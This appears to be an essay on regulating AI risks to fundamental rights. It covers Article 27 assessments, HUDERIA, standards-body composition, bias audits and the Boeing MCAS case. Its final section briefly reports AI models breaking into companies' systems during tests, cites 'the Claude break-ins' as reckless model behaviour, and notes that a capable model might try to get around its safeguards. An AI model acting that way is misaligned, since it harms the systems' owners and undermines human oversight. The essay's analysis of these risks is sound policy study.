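Defenders of risk management reply that an organisation can treat some rights as fixed limits and manage risks only within them. The agency would first rule out Design B as discriminatory, then choose the lawful design with the fewest errors.

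Gasiola, Cen and Zufall find a similar order in the AI Act, which they call "severity-first". The Act bans some uses because of how severely they interfere with rights, and considers probability only afterwards, if at all. Under a pure expected-harm approach, a catastrophic interference with a right could count as a minor risk if it was improbable enough. The Act's limits can have exceptions, however. For example, it generally bars police from using real-time facial recognition in public places, but allows it for some purposes, such as searching for missing persons.

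Human rights courts have shown that a fixed limit is compatible with an estimate of risk. In 2008 Italy wanted to deport Nassim Saadi, whom it suspected of terrorism, to Tunisia. The European Court of Human Rights found that he would face a real risk of torture there. The court assessed probability, as any risk manager would, but refused to weigh the risk to Saadi against the benefit to Italy of removing someone who might be dangerous. The first premise of the argument against risk management can therefore hold without the third.

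### Rights that courts already weigh

Most rights are not absolute. Courts usually let a government restrict them if the restriction is proportionate, which involves up to four questions: whether it has a legitimate aim, whether it helps to achieve that aim, whether something less intrusive would work as well, and whether the burden on the person is reasonable given what the restriction achieves. A restriction that passes this test is not a violation, so rights can sometimes be weighed against other interests.

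Proportionality still differs from adding up costs and benefits. The EU's Court of Justice has held that saving money can't by itself justify sex discrimination, however large the saving. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) describes a method closer to what the critics fear. It estimates the size of the risk, then allows an application if its benefits significantly outweigh the harms. If the agency used only that test, quicker decisions for 999,900 people might seem to outweigh 100 wrongful refusals, and Design B could pass.

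In *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, Mantelero (2024) supports risk assessment for rights but rejects trade-offs that put economic interests on the same level as rights. He argues that EU law doesn't allow a high risk to fundamental rights to be accepted merely because a technology is useful, as a risk might be in the chemical industry. The risk could be justified only as a necessary and proportionate restriction of rights, of the kind courts already permit. This seems the best reading of the Act, but it would be hard for a software company to apply, because the company would have to make the kind of judgment a constitutional court makes, and make it about applicants it has never met.

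### Severity scales and prevention

Assessors can compare interferences with rights without expressing the rights in money, by ranking the interferences from slight to grave. Courts do something similar when they decide which of two rights should prevail. The ranking can also take into account whether the harm is reversible and whether it falls on a group that already faces discrimination. For example, the family loses little if the agency corrects a wrongful refusal within a week, but a later apology won't restore their home if the refusal leads to an eviction.

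Courts sometimes award money for violations of rights. In 2025 the EU's General Court ordered the European Commission to pay a man €400 for unlawfully transferring his personal data to the United States. The award compensates him, but it doesn't entitle the Commission to do the same to others if it pays them. A risk manager who entered €400 as the cost of each violation would miss this difference between compensation and permission.

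The best argument for managing risks to rights is that lawsuits come too late. Families in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal lost their homes before the government admitted its mistakes, and a person who doesn't know that a tool misjudged her can't sue. Mantelero therefore values assessments made before a system is in use, when its designers can still choose a less harmful option. But as Kaminski points out, risk regulation often provides no remedy, such as compensation, for people it fails to protect, which is a reason to keep lawsuits as well.

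Rejecting all remaining risk isn't possible either. Criminal courts sometimes convict innocent people, and human caseworkers sometimes refuse eligible families. If rights forbade every activity with a known chance of violating them, no court or benefits office could operate. Rights can reasonably require that officials never plan a violation, keep reducing the errors they can foresee, and give people a real way to correct the rest.

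The argument against risk management is therefore a sound objection to adding violations together and offsetting the total with benefits, but not to using risk methods to find and prevent violations, as long as someone has settled the legal limits first.

### Article 27 of the AI Act

Article 27 of the Act requires some deployers of high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI to score people's credit or to price life and health insurance. It will apply to recruitment tools from December 2027. A city council that screens job applications with AI will have to do an assessment, but an ordinary private employer using the same tool will not.

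The council must describe how it will use the tool, for how long and how often. It must identify the groups of people the tool is likely to affect and the specific harms they may suffer. It must also explain how people will oversee the tool and what the council will do if those harms occur, including how applicants can complain. The council sends the results to the national authority, including a completed questionnaire for which the EU's AI Office must supply a template. It updates the assessment when circumstances change. The 2024 text also requires public authorities to put a summary in the EU's database.

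For the screening tool, the council might identify parents returning to work as a group at risk, because the tool could mark applicants down for career breaks. The council could then have a recruiter read every application with a long break. Mantelero insists that an assessment must show this kind of link between a risk and a measure, and evidence that the measure works. A questionnaire can help an organisation list risks, but he doubts that it can capture how a particular tool affects particular people.

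He also identifies three gaps in the law. The Act does not clearly require providers to give deployers all the information they need. It sets no specific fine for neglecting Article 27, so each country decides on penalties. Countries may also exempt their public bodies, which are the main organisations covered. Finally, the Act does not require the council to publish the full assessment.

Kaminski's worry about technology that people should not use at all also applies here, because Article 27 contains no explicit question about alternatives. Canada's government asks its departments whether they considered a non-automated process, and Mantelero recommends asking this at the start and end of an assessment.

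### The Council of Europe's HUDERIA

In November 2024, the Council of Europe adopted its own method, HUDERIA, for assessing how an AI system might affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council's 2024 treaty on AI requires countries to have some way of assessing such risks. HUDERIA supports the treaty, but neither countries nor companies have to use it.

The method has four parts. The team first analyses the context, including the system's purpose, how it was developed and where people will use it. This helps the team decide whether AI is appropriate and how thorough the rest of the assessment should be. Second, the team identifies and consults the people the system may affect. Third, it assesses each possible impact by scale (how grave it is), scope (how many people it affects), reversibility and probability. Fourth, it plans how to avoid the harm or, if that isn't possible,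 how to reduce it, restore people's position or compensate them. The team repeats the assessment as the system changes.

The harm from Design B is small in scope, but its scale is grave for a family that can't pay its rent, and an eviction is hard to reverse. Because the team records these facts separately, it can see how severe the harm is even though few people suffer it. Consulting the minority might also reveal that the surname check often fails for them, which the agency's staff may not know.

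HUDERIA addresses the objections about reversibility and consultation better than Article 27 does, but it has less legal force and sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk. A team that wanted to approve Design B could still describe the evictions as unlikely and the tool as indispensable.

### What trials have found

There is little evidence on how well either method works. Yeung was a member of the EU's expert group on AI, and Smuha coordinated it. When the group piloted its assessment list, they found an "across-the-board lack of understanding" of what a fundamental rights impact assessment involves. That pilot came before the AI Act, and some organisations have presumably learned since.

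Some public bodies have more experience. In 2024, researchers at Utrecht University published lessons from 15 assessments that used the Dutch government's questionnaire on algorithms and human rights. In 2025, Catalonia's data protection authority published a model that Mantelero helped to develop and that organisations had applied to four uses of AI, including one in human resources. These trials suggest that organisations can carry out such assessments, but they do not show whether fewer people suffer violations as a result. An assessment can also be completed with little evidence in it, as the Dutch city's rights assessment of its welfare tool was.

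*Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) similarly describes risk management as less mature for fundamental rights than for health and safety. A city could test rights assessments the same way it could test STPA, by comparing appeals between offices.

### Who should decide how much risk is acceptable?

At present, the provider usually decides how much residual risk is acceptable. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the Act's requirements into questions for companies, including "How do you define 'acceptable residual risk'?" The company knows its tool best and can answer fastest, but it also profits from accepting more risk. Smuha and Yeung cite a comparison that found toy recalls were 9 to 20 times more frequent in the EU, where most makers assess their own toys, than in the United States, which requires independent tests. Stricter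 inspections in the EU could explain part of that gap, since they also lead to recalls.

A standards committee could set one limit for everyone, but most of its members are engineers, often from large companies, and few know human rights law. Before the Act was adopted, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, concluded that such bodies seemed to lack both the expertise and the legitimacy to interpret that law, though it called its research inconclusive. Ho-Dac (2023), in *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence*, replies that standards meant to reduce risks to rights can hardly ignore rights, and that engineers can learn from these standards to notice them. She volunteers on a French standards committee and accepts many of the criticisms of the process. Her argument is persuasive for methods, such as how to test error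 rates for each group, but much less so for the limit, which the draft European standard on risk management leaves to the provider anyway.

Regulators have a better claim to set the acceptable level of risk. They answer to elected governments, can publish a draft for comment and can hold competing companies to the same level. But they may grow too close to the industry they supervise, and they can present a political choice as a technical one. Kaminski gives the example of American officials who had to decide how much of a cancer-causing substance to allow in food. They divided the doses from animal studies by 100, a number based more on intuition than on science.

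Courts are independent and have long experience with proportionality. They will have the final word on discrimination whatever a standard or regulator permits. But a court can act only when someone sues, and by then the tool may have made thousands of decisions.

The people who bear the risk have the strongest moral claim to a say, and they often know things that experts don't. Smuha and Yeung describe a study of Indonesian palm oil plantations in which auditors accepted a company's documents as proof but dismissed villagers' local knowledge as lacking evidence. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) argues that affected communities need enough information to test whether safeguards work in practice. But consultation takes time and money, and Kaminski warns that it can overburden the communities most at risk.

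Consultation cannot replace legal limits either. If the million applicants voted, the 999,900 who would lose nothing under Design B might well choose it if it were a day faster. Legislators and courts should therefore rule out discrimination before anyone discusses an acceptable error rate. A regulator could then propose a maximum rate of wrongful refusals for benefits tools, both overall and for each group, and invite objections from applicants before setting it. The provider would still have to measure its tool's errors and reduce them where it reasonably could, but it would no longer set the limit it is judged against.

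## When do ethics, compliance and engineering standards pull against each other?

Ethics principles, law and engineering standards are supposed to work in sequence. Principles supply the aims, legislators make some of them binding, and standards set out how companies can meet the law. The EU expert group's guidelines, for example, called for fairness. The AI Act then required the provider of a CV-screening tool to examine its data for bias. Neither text explains how to measure bias, so the European standards committee has been drafting prEN 18283 to define measures and requirements, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026).

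The sequence often breaks down, because a company that does what one of the three asks can make another harder to satisfy.

### Honesty and liability

An employer in New York City that uses a covered hiring tool must publish a bias audit. If the audit contains a low impact ratio, a rejected applicant could use it as evidence against the employer in a federal discrimination case.

*Null Compliance* describes an employer that took its audit down before the researchers began their study. An archived copy showed ratios below 0.8 in two demographic categories. The employer may have stopped using the tool in the city. But in interviews for a companion study, several audit firms said clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. People in the industry also said many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Their account is hard to reconcile with the published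 audits the researchers collected, in which only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8.

Employers have an understandable reason to hesitate before posting an audit, because a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more than the city's fines, which come to at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. If posting a ratio of 0.7 raises an employer's chance of losing a $5 million case from 1 to 5 per cent, it adds $200,000 to the employer's expected costs. Withholding the audit is then cheaper unless the chance of paying the maximum fine is above about 37 per cent, and the city has enforced the law far too weakly for the chance to be that high.

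The employer can avoid the dilemma by deciding that the law doesn't cover its tool. Of the 26 firms that answered the researchers' survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The employer can also avoid it by never testing the tool, because it would then have no results to disclose.

One remedy is a "safe harbour", which protects organisations from some liability if they test themselves and report honestly. No federal agency has offered one for these audits. The objection is that applicants rarely have any way other than these audits to get figures for whole groups, and a broad safe harbour would stop them from using those figures as evidence.

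Massachusetts's equal pay law offers a reasonable compromise. Since 2018, it has given employers a defence against claims under it if they reviewed their pay in good faith within the previous three years and have made reasonable progress in closing any gaps. A similar rule for hiring tools could reduce penalties for employers that publish their audits and fix the faults, while people already rejected keep their right to compensation. Congress would have to pass it, because a city can't create a defence against federal claims.

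### Fairness and privacy

To find bias against an ethnic minority, a company needs data on ethnicity, which EU data protection law restricts. The law doesn't restrict data on sex or age in the same way, so a company can test for bias against women much more easily.

DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, paid higher grants to students who lived away from their parents, and it used a risk profile to choose whom to check for fraud. The profile was based on students' age, their type of education and how far they lived from their parents. It did not include ethnicity, and the agency had no data on it. In 2024 Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, linked the agency's files to its population records and released only totals for groups. The totals showed that DUO had selected students with a non-European migration background considerably more often than others. The government apologised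 and set aside €61 million to repay students.

But an organisation that collects sensitive data to find discrimination could later use the same data to discriminate, or lose them to a thief. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority used data it held on applicants' nationality to decide whom to investigate. The Dutch data protection authority fined it €2.75 million in 2021. Members of a persecuted minority may also have good reasons not to tell an employer about their background, whatever assurances the employer gives.

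The AI Act originally let only providers of high-risk systems use sensitive personal data to find and correct bias, and only when strictly necessary. In its Digital Omnibus of November 2025, the Commission proposed extending this permission to organisations that use these systems and to developers of other AI, and relaxing the test from "strictly necessary" to "necessary". The EU's data protection authorities objected to the weaker test. Legislators accepted the extension but kept the "strictly necessary" test.

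The extension matters because the software company may never see the employer's applicants, while the employer knows who applied and who got an interview. But more organisations may now hold sensitive data, some for systems that could do little harm. The exception also doesn't require applicants to answer questions about their ethnicity, so employers will still have gaps in their data.

One way to ease the conflict, shown by the Dutch statistics office, is to let a trusted outsider hold the sensitive data and release only totals. Another is randomised response, a survey method from the 1960s. Each applicant privately tosses a coin before saying whether she belongs to a minority. She answers truthfully if it lands heads; otherwise she tosses again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Members of the minority therefore say "yes" three-quarters of the time and everyone else a quarter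 of the time.

If m of n people belong to the minority, the expected number of "yes" answers is 0.75m + 0.25(n − m). Rearranging this gives an estimate:

m = 2 × (number of "yes" answers) − n/2

Suppose 10,000 people apply and 3,500 say "yes", so an estimated 2,000 are minority applicants. Of the 4,000 people who advance, 1,250 said "yes", so an estimated 500 are from the minority. The minority's selection rate is 25 per cent, compared with about 44 per cent for everyone else, and its impact ratio is about 0.57. The employer can find this serious gap without knowing for certain which group any applicant belongs to.

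The method needs many applicants, because with only 100 the random variation from the coin tosses would obscure the result. Each answer still reveals something about the applicant's likely ethnicity, so data protection law may apply to it. But an employer that gets 50,000 applications a year could learn a great deal this way at little risk to anyone.

### Expertise and legitimacy

Even with perfect data, someone has to choose how to measure bias. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, show how a choice that looks technical can conceal a judgement about fairness. In their example of facial recognition, one possible measure averages the error rates of all groups, while another compares the best-served group with the worst-served.

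| | Errors per 1,000 people in groups A, B, C and D | Average | Worst group divided by best |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 1, 1, 1, 9 | 3 | 9 |
| System 2 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 1 |

These figures are invented. The systems are equally good on average, but System 1 fails people in group D nine times as often as people in any other group. The ratio shows this difference, but it is unstable when errors are rare, because one extra mistake can double it. A committee that writes either measure into a standard is partly deciding what counts as fair treatment.

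In 2021 the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius predicted that standards bodies would do much of the real rule-making under the AI Act, and doubted that these bodies had the expertise to deal with fundamental rights. Standards bodies are private organisations that usually sell their documents, so a rejected job applicant might have to pay to find out what the hiring tool's provider was supposed to do.

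The EU's Court of Justice has gradually come to treat harmonised standards more like law. In 2016, in a dispute between an Irish builder and a supplier of crushed rock, it held that such standards form part of EU law. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, then asked the Commission for copies of four standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, and a lower court upheld the refusal in 2021.

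In March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that decision. It reasoned that the public had an overriding interest in seeing the four documents, because people may need to read a standard to check whether a product complies with the law. The court did not abolish copyright in standards. Gornet and Maxwell point out that it is unclear whether the EU must now publish every harmonised standard or only supply copies on request.

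The ruling gives the public access too late to help people who want to influence a standard. The European Commission argues that a draft has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites it, and that the ruling therefore doesn't apply to drafts or to the minutes of the meetings where experts write them. By that reasoning, the public gained a right to see EN 18286, the quality management standard, only in October 2026, when the text was already final. People can comment on drafts during the public enquiry, but by then the experts have made most of the choices.

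Those experts are hard to identify because their code of conduct bars them from revealing one another's identity or employer without consent. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates lobbying, therefore searched LinkedIn and public documents for people who said they worked on the AI committee. It found 143, as reported in *Bias baked in* (2025). Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55 per cent. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society.

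The committee's own survey, which received 146 responses from 195 eligible members and observers in spring 2025, had a different result. According to the Commission, more than half of the experts represented civil society, public authorities, academia or themselves. Both counts could be roughly right, because people who advertise their committee work on LinkedIn may be more likely to work in business, and some of the survey's "independents" may be consultants with corporate clients.

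Head counts also don't show differences in resources. A multinational can join the national standards body in each country where it has an office. An anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about a meeting where people from seven countries expressed very similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager.

The Commission still has a good case for involving companies, because they will be the main users of the standards and because writing a test that laboratories can repeat requires people who have built such systems. Companies don't control the whole process. A body that represents small firms leads the group drafting the risk management standard, and the EU pays consumer and trade union organisations to take part. National standards bodies also vote on the drafts. According to ETUC, the draft of EN 18286 failed to get enough votes in January 2026 and attracted 1,288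 comments, so the experts had to revise it.

Pressure to finish the standards may weaken these checks. In October 2025, the standards bodies let some drafts skip a final vote and asked for small drafting groups of experts who were already active (ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025)). Small groups write faster, but a charity that can spare one person for a few hours a month is unlikely to be in them.

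Gornet and Maxwell suggest that standards should define terms, describe ways to measure bias and set out how to run a risk assessment, but leave it to regulators and judges to decide which definition of fairness suits a particular use and how much unfairness is tolerable. This division fits engineers' expertise and the courts' role. But companies want standards so that they can be sure their products are legal, and a standard that sets no limits on unfairness can't give them that assurance. If regulators don't set those limits either, providers will set their own.

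Publishing the experts' employers and clients would be an improvement that takes little effort. Corporate Europe Observatory asked for this in a complaint about the Commission. The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case on 25 November without finding maladministration, but she asked the Commission for more transparency.

### Proof of compliance and safety

Symbolic compliance means taking visible steps to comply with a law without achieving its purpose. The American sociologist Lauren Edelman developed the idea by studying employers after the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The Act banned discrimination but gave little guidance on how to prevent it, so companies set up equal-opportunity offices and complaint procedures. Judges came to accept these as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. Kroll and colleagues see the same danger in AI when an organisation carries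 out risk management as an end in itself.

Investigators later examined the certification of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner in detail. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor, which measured the angle of the wing to the oncoming air.

Under American rules, no single fault may cause a failure that would destroy an airliner. Boeing complied on paper by rating an unwanted activation of MCAS as less severe than that. The rating depended on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, one of Boeing's pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond and described the result as catastrophic.

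Boeing later made MCAS much more powerful but did not send the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) an updated safety assessment. It also argued that a similar system had worked well on a military tanker, although the tanker's version compared two sensors. Boeing had a commercial reason to play down the change, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training for pilots.

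The FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees, and it certified the aircraft in March 2017. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings made MCAS repeatedly push down the noses of two aircraft until they crashed, killing all 346 people on board. A House of Representatives committee concluded in 2020 that the regulatory system was flawed because two aircraft that complied with the rules had crashed within five months.

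Symbolic compliance is only part of the explanation. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and no paperwork system works well if people lie in it. But the deception doesn't explain the untested assumption about pilots, which engineers could have questioned because it was in the analysis.

The US Navy's experience with submarines is a good argument for demanding documentary proof. Since 1963 the navy's SUBSAFE programme has required evidence that work on a submarine's hull meets its specification. Kroll and colleagues report that the only submarine under the programme to be lost in an accident since then was the *Scorpion*, after the navy had cut safety-critical work from its overhaul to return it to service sooner. Records also let investigators find out what went wrong, as they did at Boeing. If a company never had to prove anything, it could easily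 do less for safety rather than more.

Evidence is most useful when it comes from someone outside the project testing the assumption that the safety argument depends on. For the screening tool, that assumption might be that recruiters will notice wrong scores. The employer could deliberately give 50 strong CVs low scores and count how many the recruiters put forward anyway. If they put forward only three, the employer shouldn't describe human oversight as a safeguard, however good its training records are.

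Someone also needs the power to act on the result. In 2006 the sociologists Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly compared diversity programmes at 708 American workplaces over three decades. Training had little effect on how many women and Black people became managers, while making particular people responsible for progress worked better. Kroll and colleagues warn that an official critic who lacks independence, information, protection from retaliation or influence over decisions can make a process look rigorous without making anything safer.

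### Present discrimination and severe future harm

The last conflict is between researchers who disagree about which harms deserve attention first. In a March 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 and asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation. Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and two colleagues replied that the letter distracted from harm that companies were already doing, including the exploitation of workers, the use of people's data without permission, and the concentration of power in a few firms.

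People who put present harms first can point to actual victims. Families in the Netherlands lost their homes, and auditors can count how many people a tool wrongly rejects. Estimates of a future catastrophe are much less certain, but the expected losses can be large enough to outweigh almost anything else. If AI has a one in a thousand chance of killing a billion people, the expected loss is a million lives, but at one in a billion it is a single life. Nobody has the data to choose between these probabilities, so whoever picks one largely decides whether present harms or future catastrophe comes first.

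People who put severe harms first reply that uncertainty is no reason to ignore the danger of irreversible harm. No court could remedy a pandemic the way it can order an employer to compensate a rejected applicant. Their case has also become less speculative because, by the end of 2026, AI models had broken into real companies' systems during tests and defeated a hardened practice network without help.

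Kroll and colleagues side with the first group. They reject questions about risk "from AI" that treat AI itself as the disaster, and they criticise researchers who ask such questions for relying on a narrow set of technical fixes and ignoring decades of safety science. They also argue that surprising behaviour in complex software is not evidence of inherently new capabilities. The criticism about safety science is fair, because the Claude break-ins involved a badly configured test environment as well as the model's reckless behaviour. The argument about capabilities is less convincing now that a model can plan and carry out an attack by itself, which is a danger that earlier software did not pose.

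Talk of catastrophe may not distract people from immediate harms such as bias. In survey experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read about existential risk became more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms. The study measured only public opinion, so it can't show how the debate affects research budgets or legislators' time, which are more limited.

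Safety engineering gives the two groups a common method, STPA, which traces how people, software and organisations could together cause a loss. Whether STPA is applied to a welfare tool or to a model that attacks networks, the team will look for missing feedback, untested assumptions and people who lack the authority to stop a system. Both groups can therefore support some of the same measures, such as independent access for evaluators and compulsory incident reports.

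Hazard analysis doesn't determine which losses a team should list or which it should address first. Suppose a company can study whether its AI model treats minorities unfairly in hiring or whether the model could help criminals attack a power station, but not both. A hazard analysis can show how each harm might happen, but the company still has to weigh a frequent harm to individuals against a rare harm to millions. The method may also need additions from computer security because a capable AI model, unlike a valve, might try to get around its safeguards.

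Legislators can avoid part of this choice by giving each problem its own rules and regulators. The AI Act partly does this, with requirements for high-risk uses such as recruitment and separate duties for developers of the most capable models. The developers' duties on severe risks began more than two years before the rules for hiring tools will apply. Much of that gap is due to late standards, so it is not good evidence that legislators care more about catastrophe than about discrimination.
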